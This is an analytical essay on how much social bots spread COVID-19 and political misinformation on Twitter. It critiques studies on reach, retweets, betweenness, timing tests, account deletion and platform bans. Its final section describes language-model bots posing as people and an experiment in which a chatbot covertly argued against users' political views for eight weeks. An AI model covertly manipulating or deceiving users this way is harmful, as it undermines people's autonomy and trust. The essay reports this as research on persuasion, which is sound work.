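Gallotti, Valle and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the risks of "infodemics" in response to COVID-19 epidemics*, collected 112.6 million tweets about the pandemic in 64 languages, posted between 21 January and 10 March 2020. Their detection software attributed 40.4% of them to bots. To estimate how many people each tweet could reach, they counted the followers of the account that posted it. The averages varied enormously:

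| Kind of account | Average number of followers |
|---|---|
| Unverified human | 660 |
| Unverified bot | 1,400 |
| Verified human | 51,000 |
| Verified bot | 240,000 |

On these averages, one tweet from a verified bot could reach as many followers as 171 tweets from an unverified one. But Gallotti and colleagues explain that the "verified bots" might be broadcasters or celebrities with automated feeds, so they were hardly covert. Bots that posed as ordinary people would be among the unverified ones.

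The team then calculated an "infodemic risk index" for each country:

risk = followers reached by unreliable links / followers reached by all rated links

Suppose a broadcaster with 240,000 followers tweets one reliable link, and a bot with 1,400 followers tweets 20 unreliable ones. The bot posted 95% of the links, but the index is 28,000 / 268,000, or about 0.10.

Verified accounts contributed most of the risk in the United States, while unverified accounts did in Italy until the outbreak began there and the risk index fell sharply. Verified accounts also played a large part in Venezuela and Russia. Unverified accounts, whether human or automated, linked to unreliable sites more often than verified ones did, but had much smaller audiences.

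The American result supports the view that prominent people and media outlets mattered more than covert bots. However, almost two-fifths of the websites the team counted as unreliable were political or satirical, so a high index doesn't necessarily mean people saw many false claims. Follower counts are also a rough guide to what people saw. Gallotti and colleagues call their measure a lower bound because it leaves out people a message reached beyond an account's own followers. But it includes followers who never opened Twitter that day and counts a person twice if they follow two of the accounts, so it could easily be too high.

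### Retweets

Verified accounts also attracted more attention than bots in two political conflicts before the pandemic. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied tweets about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and the 2018 French Yellow Vest protests. They classed about 40% of accounts as unverified bots and about 60% as humans. Fewer than 1% were "media" accounts, which behaved like bots but were verified. The researchers then shuffled these labels among the accounts many times to estimate how many retweets each group would have sent and received by chance.

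Bots retweeted others more than chance would predict, but media accounts received the most retweets relative to their numbers, even after the researchers adjusted for follower counts. Bots received only slightly more than humans. Mutual retweeting was rare, and most accounts that did it were human. If the bots' owners hoped that famous accounts would retweet them in return, as Xu and Sasahara later suggested, the strategy failed.

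The researchers also asked whether bots had made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than on the web. Outlets that did unusually well on Twitter had more bots retweeting them, but also more humans, and bots didn't make up a larger share of their retweeters.

These results compare typical accounts, but a large group can have influence even if few of its members do. Media accounts were so few that they received only a small fraction of all retweets, and bots interacted with more people than media accounts did. González-Bailón and De Domenico think bots may have counteracted the media's influence among some users. The 40% figure is also very high, and as in the study by Gallotti and colleagues, which De Domenico co-wrote, the "bots" may include many people who were very active on Twitter.

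*A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that during controversial political events, 19% of interactions on Twitter went from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots. The rest were between humans (76%) or between bots (2%). About 90% of interactions from bots were therefore directed at humans, while only about 4% of those from humans were directed at bots.

### Direct and indirect influence

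The number of retweets an account receives is a measure of its direct influence. An account can also have indirect influence by carrying messages between people who would not otherwise see each other's tweets. Researchers usually measure this with betweenness, which counts the pairs of other accounts whose shortest connecting path passes through the account. If a pair has several equally short paths, each counts as a fraction.

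Suppose Ann tweets a rumour and Ben retweets it. A bot retweets it after Ben does, Cal gets it from the bot, and Dee gets it from Cal. The bot lies between Ann and Cal, Ann and Dee, Ben and Cal, and Ben and Dee, so its betweenness is 4. The bot passed the rumour directly to only one person, but without the bot the rumour would not have reached Cal or Dee by this route.

Twitter's data hide this chain, because they link all four retweets to Ann:

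| Account | Accounts it passed the rumour to | Real betweenness | Retweets in Twitter's data | Betweenness in Twitter's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bot | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these data, a bot that only retweets always has a betweenness of zero. To score higher, it must retweet somebody and also write a tweet that somebody else retweets. Suppose the bot retweets Ann's tweet about vaccines, and Cal retweets the bot's own joke about lockdown. The data then contain a path from Ann to Cal through the bot, although no message passed from Ann to Cal.

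### The week of the laboratory-leak debate

Weng and Lin (2022), in *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, used betweenness to argue that bots had more indirect influence than humans, while verified accounts had more direct influence. They studied 120,118 tweets from 23 to 29 May 2021, a week when many people were searching Google for "Wuhan lab". They report that 29% of the accounts were bots, and that these bots did much to spread the agenda but did not set it.

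The 29% is probably a share of tweets, not of accounts. Weng and Lin count 34,935 bots, 82,688 humans and 2,495 unscored accounts. These add up to 120,118, which is exactly the number of tweets, while their whole retweet network had only 100,113 accounts.

Most of these tweets weren't about the laboratory either. Weng and Lin analysed a random 1% of a general collection of pandemic tweets. "Wuhan" appeared 3,903 times in the text, so at most about 3% of the sampled tweets mentioned it. "Vaccine" appeared more than twice as often.

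Of the 30 most retweeted accounts, 22 were verified. Jack Posobiec, an American right-wing activist, ranked first, and the list also included Narendra Modi, Bernie Sanders, Reuters and a South Korean music company. None of the 30 accounts that retweeted most often was verified, and several had "bot" in their names.

The evidence on indirect influence is much weaker. Weng and Lin looked at the 30 accounts with the highest betweenness, and Botometer classed 19 of the 29 it could score as bots. That is far more than we would expect if bots posted 29% of the tweets. But even the top account had a betweenness of only 440.5, in a network with about 10 billion ordered pairs of accounts, and more than 99% of accounts had a betweenness of zero.

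The sampling makes such small numbers almost inevitable. A path with two retweets appears in a 1% sample only if both are selected, a one in 10,000 chance. A high score meant only that an account had both retweeted somebody and written something that others retweeted. At least three of the 30 accounts had names that referred to the Indian National Congress, a political party, so they may have been discussing Indian politics. The results don't show that any of the 30 carried claims about the laboratory from one group to another.

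Weng and Lin didn't test which accounts raised a subject first, so their statement about the agenda is an interpretation. It fits the finding that verified accounts received most of the retweets, but an obscure account could still have introduced a claim that a famous one later repeated.

The origin of the virus is also a poor subject for measuring misinformation, because it is still disputed. Weng and Lin treat the laboratory-leak theory as a conspiracy theory and discuss it alongside claims of biological warfare. But a laboratory accident is a different claim from a deliberate attack, and a tweet could mention the laboratory without endorsing either. On 26 May, in the middle of the week they studied, President Biden announced that he had asked American intelligence agencies to investigate whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Many people who mentioned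 the laboratory that week were probably just sharing this news.

### Reconstructing the path

Researchers can try to work out the path a tweet took. *#DebateNight* (2018) estimates each account's influence by considering every path that fits the order of the retweets. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) uses information about who follows whom, which is more realistic, but people also find tweets through searches and recommendations.

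DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, tested how much these choices matter. For each retweet, they considered everyone who had already shared the tweet and calculated the probability that each of them was the source:

probability = γ × follower share + (1 − γ) × recency share

Accounts with more followers have a higher follower share, and accounts that posted more recently have a higher recency share. The researchers choose γ, which sets the weight given to followers.

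Suppose an author with 100,000 followers posts a tweet, and a bot with 1,000 followers retweets it. A person then retweets it 1,000 seconds after the author posted and ten seconds after the bot did. The bot has about 1% of the two accounts' combined followers but, on one of the team's settings, almost 100% of the recency share. If γ is 0.25, the probability that the person got the tweet from the bot is about 75%. If γ is 0.75, it is about 26%. The bot's apparent influence therefore depends on the choice of γ, which nobody can check.

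DeVerna and colleagues applied nine combinations of settings to 10,000 tweets about the 2022 American midterm elections and compared the resulting rankings of accounts with the ranking from Twitter's own data. The correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only between 0.19 and 0.33. In the most extreme comparison, between the top 5% of accounts in each ranking, only about 10% of the accounts on either list were on both.

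The researchers conclude that Twitter's data exaggerate the influence of original authors and understate that of accounts that pass tweets on. Rankings of superspreaders that use such data, like those in DeVerna's 2022 study, may therefore be partly wrong. The researchers didn't separate bots from humans, so this doesn't show that bots' influence was understated. Their method also assumes that earlier retweeters were possible sources, so it was bound to attribute less influence to original authors. They acknowledge that it isn't necessarily more accurate than other methods, since researchers have no record of the paths tweets actually took.

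### The first seconds

The best-known evidence that bots moved first comes from before the pandemic. For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 low-credibility websites between May 2016 and March 2017. They captured every public tweet with such a link, which helps in studying timing because a sample can easily miss the first tweet.

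The team chose the 1,000 articles that spread most widely and looked at 60,000 of the accounts that had shared them. They compared the bot scores of accounts that shared an article at different points in the hour after it first appeared on Twitter. Accounts with high scores were especially common in the first few seconds. The researchers suggest that these bots exposed many people to an article early, making it more likely to go viral.

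Other findings make this plausible. Humans retweeted low-credibility links from likely bots as much as from other humans. Bots also tended to mention people with large followings, presumably because their operators hoped those people would share the link. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal voting.

However, Shao and colleagues analyzed the timing of bot activity only for articles that became popular. If bots were just as quick to share the thousands of articles that never became popular, their early activity wouldn't explain why others did. To test whether it does, the researchers would need to compare similar articles with and without early sharing by bots.

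Bots may also have posted first because a website can program an account to tweet each article as soon as it appears. Such accounts would then post most of the tweets in the first few seconds, even if they had no followers.

### Tests of who came first

The pandemic studies described so far don't show whether bots acted first. Xu and Sasahara compared bots' and humans' activity on the same days, which can't reveal the order in which they acted. Ferrara found that conspiracy phrases from high-scoring accounts peaked in February 2020, before low-scoring accounts became busy again in March, but the low-scoring accounts were mostly discussing something else.

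A lagged correlation between the number of bot tweets on one day and the number of human tweets on the next is a better start. If bots led the discussion, this correlation should be stronger than the one between human tweets and the next day's bot tweets. But popular subjects usually stay popular for several days, so bot tweets may correlate with the next day's human tweets only because humans were already tweeting about the same subjects.

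A Granger test deals with this problem. Researchers first predict today's human tweets from yesterday's human tweets, then check whether adding yesterday's bot tweets improves the prediction:

human tweets today = a + b × human tweets yesterday + c × bot tweets yesterday + error

If c is clearly different from zero, the bots' activity helps predict what humans will do next. Researchers then swap the two groups to test whether human activity helps predict what bots will do next.

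Duan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System*, applied this test to the early pandemic. They analysed 1.66 million tweets and 50,356 news stories from March to May 2020. Using a Botometer threshold of 0.7, they classed 9% of accounts as bots. They identified 33 topics and measured the daily attention each received from bots, humans, and conservative, centrist and liberal news outlets.

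Increases in human tweets about panic buying predicted later increases in bot tweets about it, but not the other way round. The effect took about ten days to fade. The researchers concluded that, across all the topics, bots amplified public discussion more than news coverage. They also found that bot activity predicted later coverage in partisan outlets, in ways that suited each outlet's politics.

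Bots seem to have followed ordinary users on some subjects and preceded journalists on others. Duan and colleagues cite research showing that journalists treat retweets and likes as signs of public interest. Bots could therefore influence people who never used Twitter by helping to persuade Fox News or MSNBC that a story was popular.

But a shared news event can produce the same result without bots influencing people. Suppose a story breaks late on Monday evening. Bots post 500 tweets about it before midnight, and people post 2,000 the next day, after reading the morning news. If this happens often enough, bot tweets will predict the next day's human tweets, and bots will appear to lead in a Granger test, even though people would have posted the same tweets without the bots.

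Duan and colleagues reduced this problem by removing 646 Twitter accounts that belonged to influential news outlets, though many smaller automated feeds probably remained. The researchers say the test can't establish cause. The number of comparisons is also a reason for caution, because testing bots against four other groups in both directions for each of 33 subjects requires 264 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 13 of these would appear to show an effect by chance. The result for panic buying is less likely to be a fluke, because its p-value was 0.001.

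Daily figures can also miss influence that happens quickly. If a bot retweets a claim at noon and 500 people retweet it by dinner, a daily count doesn't show who went first. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, a study of climate protests, counted tweets every five minutes and found that the direction of influence between bots and humans depended heavily on the subject. Shorter intervals make it easier to see who posted first, but bots and people may still post a few minutes apart because both are reacting to the same event, such as a speech on live television.

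*Bibliometric Analysis of Granger Causality Studies* describes research by Cai and colleagues on public health information in China, in which the sentiment of bots predicted that of humans and vice versa. The two groups may have influenced each other, or they may have reacted to the same news at different speeds.

None of these pandemic studies used the order of individual retweets, which would be more precise. Twitter recorded the time of each retweet, so researchers can check whether bots were among the first to share a tweet. But the person who retweeted next may have seen the tweet through its author rather than a bot. Operators can also program bots to look for tweets that are already gaining likes and retweets, as Duan and colleagues point out. Early bot activity would then be a sign that a tweet was about to become popular anyway.

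Comparing people who followed a bot with similar people who didn't would test the bot's influence much better than looking only at the order of retweets. If the followers were more likely than the others to share a tweet after the bot retweeted it, but not before, that would be evidence that the bot influenced them.

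## Whether there would have been less misinformation without bots

Even proof that bots influenced some people wouldn't show how much less misinformation there would have been without them. Suppose a false story gets 1,000 shares, 150 from bots and 850 from humans, and 5% of the human shares (about 43) are retweets of bots. Without the bots, the story would lose the 150 bot shares and at most those 43 human shares, or about 190 in total. It would lose fewer if some of the 43 people had found the story elsewhere and shared it anyway.

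The answer changes a lot with the 5%:

| Human shares that depended on bots | Total shares lost without bots |
|---|---|
| 0% | 150 (15%) |
| 5% | 193 (19%) |
| 20% | 320 (32%) |
| 50% | 575 (58%) |

Researchers have often estimated how much misinformation bots share themselves, though with unreliable tools. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, for example, likely bots were 6% of the accounts that shared low-credibility links in 2016 and 2017, but they posted 31% of the tweets containing those links. The figures in *A new sociology of humans and machines* give a rough idea of how often humans respond to bots. They imply that about 4% of humans' interactions during political events were with bots, though these weren't specifically retweets of false stories.

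Nobody has measured how many human shares would have disappeared without the bots. The number can't be calculated from Twitter's data because Twitter credits every retweet to the original author. Bots might also have persuaded people to share the story by making it look popular. The limit of 190 therefore holds only if bots influenced people solely through original tweets. But if the bots had few followers, losing 15% of the shares would reduce the story's audience by much less than 15%.

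### Deleting bots from a network

Shao and colleagues tried to estimate the importance of bots by deleting accounts from a retweet network. The network contained 227,363 accounts and covered retweets of links to low-credibility articles in the six months before the 2016 American election. They ranked the accounts by bot score, by how much they retweeted and by how much others retweeted them. They deleted accounts one at a time, together with all their connections, and counted the retweets and different articles that remained.

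Deleting the most retweeted accounts worked best, and most of those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Deleting the most bot-like accounts was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles, and it also greatly reduced retweets once about 10% of the accounts were deleted. The researchers concluded that removing the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots could virtually eliminate the spread of these links.

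But 10% of the network is about 23,000 accounts. If only 6% of accounts scored above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, as in their sample, deleting 10% would remove every account they classed as a bot and thousands they classed as human. DeVerna and colleagues found a smaller effect in a similar test on tweets from 2020. Most retweets remained after they deleted over 2,000 of the most bot-like accounts, but that was only about 4% of the accounts they ranked, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

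The simulation also assumes that nobody replaces a deleted account. If a bot tweets an article and 100 people retweet it, deleting the bot removes all 100 retweets, even though some of those people might have found the article through somebody else. This exaggerates the importance of bots that write popular tweets. The simulation understates the importance of bots that only retweet, because deleting one removes its own retweets but not those of people who saw the tweet because of it.

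Bot operators can replace accounts too. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that after a purge in February 2019, new bots started operating that month and the next. Twitter removed many of these in August. The paper suggests that the operators were responding to the purges. If so, removing bots only once would have had little lasting effect.

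A more realistic simulation would also include when accounts post. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, which models the 2020 American election, draws follower counts from the accounts that were active at each stage of a story's spread. Removing a large account that regularly shares false stories in the first five minutes therefore matters more than removing a small one that shares them hours later. The paper also raises the possibility that enough small accounts would share a story to keep it spreading without the large ones.

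### Twitter's measures against cancer misinformation

Researchers can also use Twitter's policy changes to test this outside a simulation. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn looked for lasting changes in cancer misinformation after Twitter introduced three kinds of measures. In February 2017, Twitter announced that it would remove malicious accounts and content, in June 2018 that it would reduce the visibility of suspicious ones, and in September 2020 that it would inform users, for example with warning labels.

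The researchers began with 81 claims about cancer that fact-checkers had rejected, including that marijuana cures it. They searched for matching tweets by American users from 2011 to 2021 and found 268,280. A program trained on 2,000 hand-labelled tweets then picked out those that supported the claims, with about 80% accuracy. Averaging across several Botometer thresholds, the researchers classed 48.5% of the accounts as bots, and these posted 59.1% of the tweets.

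The statistical model estimates whether the monthly level of misinformation shifted after each measure and stayed there, after allowing for trends and seasons. Its coefficients are powers of ten. For example, the coefficient for the effect of removal on the number of bots is −0.804, and 10 to the power of −0.804 is about 0.16, which means a fall of 84%. Converting all the coefficients in this way gives:

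| | Removal | Reduced visibility | Informing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bots | −84% | −87% | −72% |
| Tweets by bots | −98% | −86% | −33% (not significant) |
| Number of humans | +71% (not significant) | +10% (not significant) | −48% (not significant) |
| Tweets by humans | +77% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −50% (not significant) |

Karami and colleagues found no significant fall in people's sharing of cancer misinformation after the bots declined, which suggests that people weren't sharing it mainly because of bots.

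However, the estimates for humans are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of removal on humans' tweets runs from a fall of about 47% to a nearly sixfold increase. If 5% or even 20% of human shares had depended on bots, this study could easily have missed it. The measures may also have affected people directly. The best estimate is that humans' tweets halved after Twitter began informing users, but the data are also consistent with no change.

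The results for bots are less secure than they look. Botometer couldn't score suspended accounts, so the data exclude them even for the months before their suspension. The fall in bots therefore can't come from permanent bans, and must come from surviving accounts that stopped posting these claims or from fewer new ones starting to post them. That could be deterrence, as the researchers argue. But Botometer is also unreliable for inactive accounts. Someone who tweeted about a miracle cure in 2013 and then abandoned Twitter might later get a high bot score and look like a bot that had been deterred.

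There was no control group either, such as a similar topic or platform that the measures didn't affect. The researchers checked that Google searches for "cancer" had stayed stable, which makes a general change in interest less likely but doesn't rule out other changes on Twitter in the same years.

Karami and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other health topics, because malicious networks often post about several subjects. But they also note that cancer myths persist for years, while misinformation about a crisis surges and fades. Operators who want to exploit a sudden crisis might accept a high risk of suspension if their accounts only need to last a few weeks. Two of the three measures began before the pandemic. If the estimates are right, Twitter had already lost most bots of this kind by 2020, and the pandemic studies examined those that remained or had arrived since. The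 only measure introduced during the pandemic had no significant effect on how much bots tweeted.

### Banning people

There is better evidence about the effects of removing human spreaders. In the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts that it linked to misinformation. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 American users before and after the ban. The panel members were real people whom researchers had matched to voter records, according to *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024).

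According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter banned 1,361 members of the panel, about 0.2% of the total, who had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation. People who had followed banned accounts then shared less misinformation. Danelski reports that they had posted more links to unreliable websites than the panel average before the bans, but fewer afterwards. The number of "supersharers" fell by more than half, from about 600.

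This is the same kind of indirect effect as the hypothetical 5%, but for people instead of bots. Its size is unknown, because the attack may also have changed what people shared. Some QAnon supporters, for example, left Twitter without being banned. McCabe and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the events around it.

The results for COVID-19 vaccines were less encouraging. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and divided the accounts into 25 communities according to who retweeted whom. Twitter began removing false claims about vaccines in December 2020, and in March 2021 introduced a "five strikes" policy under which repeat offenders lost their accounts.

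After Twitter introduced its policies, the most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of the tweets, as Twitter intended. But other sceptical communities became more active, and sceptics' overall share rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. Retweets of their tweets rose from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200. After the January ban, the community around Donald Trump's account also produced a smaller share of the tweets, but communities of right-wing influencers and commentators produced a larger one.

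Other accounts may have replaced the banned ones. If the same thing happened after bots were banned, even the 150 shares in the example might not disappear. But sceptics' share of tweets can rise even if they don't tweet more. Suppose they post 25 tweets a day throughout, while everyone else drops from 75 to 17 because they have been vaccinated and lost interest. The sceptics' share would rise from 25% to 60%. Broniatowski and colleagues compared sceptics with pro-vaccine communities, so this objection applies to some of their other results too, but it doesn't explain the rise in retweets per follower.

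The researchers say their results are consistent with ineffective policies but don't claim that the policies caused the increases. They didn't separate bots from humans. Their finding also doesn't directly contradict that of McCabe and colleagues, who studied misinformation links around the Capitol attack, while these researchers studied tweets about vaccines over almost three years. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers still don't agree on whether such bans work.

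One reason for the disagreement is that banned users can move to other platforms. In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), the researcher Manoel Ribeiro points out that a fall on Twitter may be offset by an increase on platforms such as Telegram or Gab. Removing a superspreader also doesn't remove the deeper distrust of medicine that, according to Pierri and colleagues, may be why vaccine misinformation had an audience on Twitter.

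### Changing people's minds

Misinformation could also have spread less without bots if the bots were changing what people believed. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* comes closest to the comparison needed to test a bot's influence. It matched people who had interacted with bots during climate protests in late 2019 with similar people who hadn't. Those who had interacted with bots later posted more negative tweets, but their engagement with the protests didn't change. The bots may not have caused the negativity, since people who argue with strangers online may already be in a worse mood, and matching can only remove differences that researchers can observe. More negative tweets also aren't evidence that people's beliefs changed.

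In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured beliefs directly by surveying 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign. They also checked which tweets from Russian accounts could have appeared in these users' feeds. Just 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents.

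In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four tweets a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most people who saw the Russian tweets didn't follow the accounts that wrote them, but followed ordinary users who had retweeted them. A covert account can therefore reach far beyond its own followers, but only if real people pass on its messages.

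Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting. An insignificant result could mean that a study is too small to detect an effect, so they also tested which effect sizes they could rule out. For 17 of their 18 measures of attitudes and polarisation, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They estimated that exposure changed Trump's vote among the respondents by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

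These results make large effects on the average user unlikely, but they don't settle the question for COVID-19. The study was observational, and the Russian accounts included trolls run by people. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas in March 2020 few had any about hydroxychloroquine, and people may be easier to influence on a subject they have only just heard of. A false medical claim could also do serious harm even if it persuaded only a few people to drink bleach.

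### Bots that can write and argue

Bots that use language models can hold a conversation, unlike most bots in 2020, so humans might retweet them more often or change their minds after talking to them. The hypothetical 5% could then be much higher. Bot operators would also find it easier to replace a banned account with another convincing one.

Language models can persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A bot posting short replies on a social network would lose some of that advantage, though it could talk to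 far more people at once than a person could.

People would also need to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

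Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade: after five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users, even though the researchers had chosen an easy subject to bring up. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

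Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, the average effect on them would be only about 0.057 standard deviations. The covert chatbot usually mentioned basic income in passing, which is much weaker than a conversation devoted to it.

A bot on a social network faces a similar problem, since most users can scroll past it. But unlike the chatbot in this experiment, it can pose as a person, seek out users already discussing vaccines, and use other bots to make the views it posts look common. Velez and colleagues tested none of these tactics, and their participants knew they were using an AI. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that fluent bots would persuade large numbers of people just by being present. It is weaker evidence about whether they could persuade someone who is frightened by a new disease and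 asks strangers online whether a vaccine is safe.
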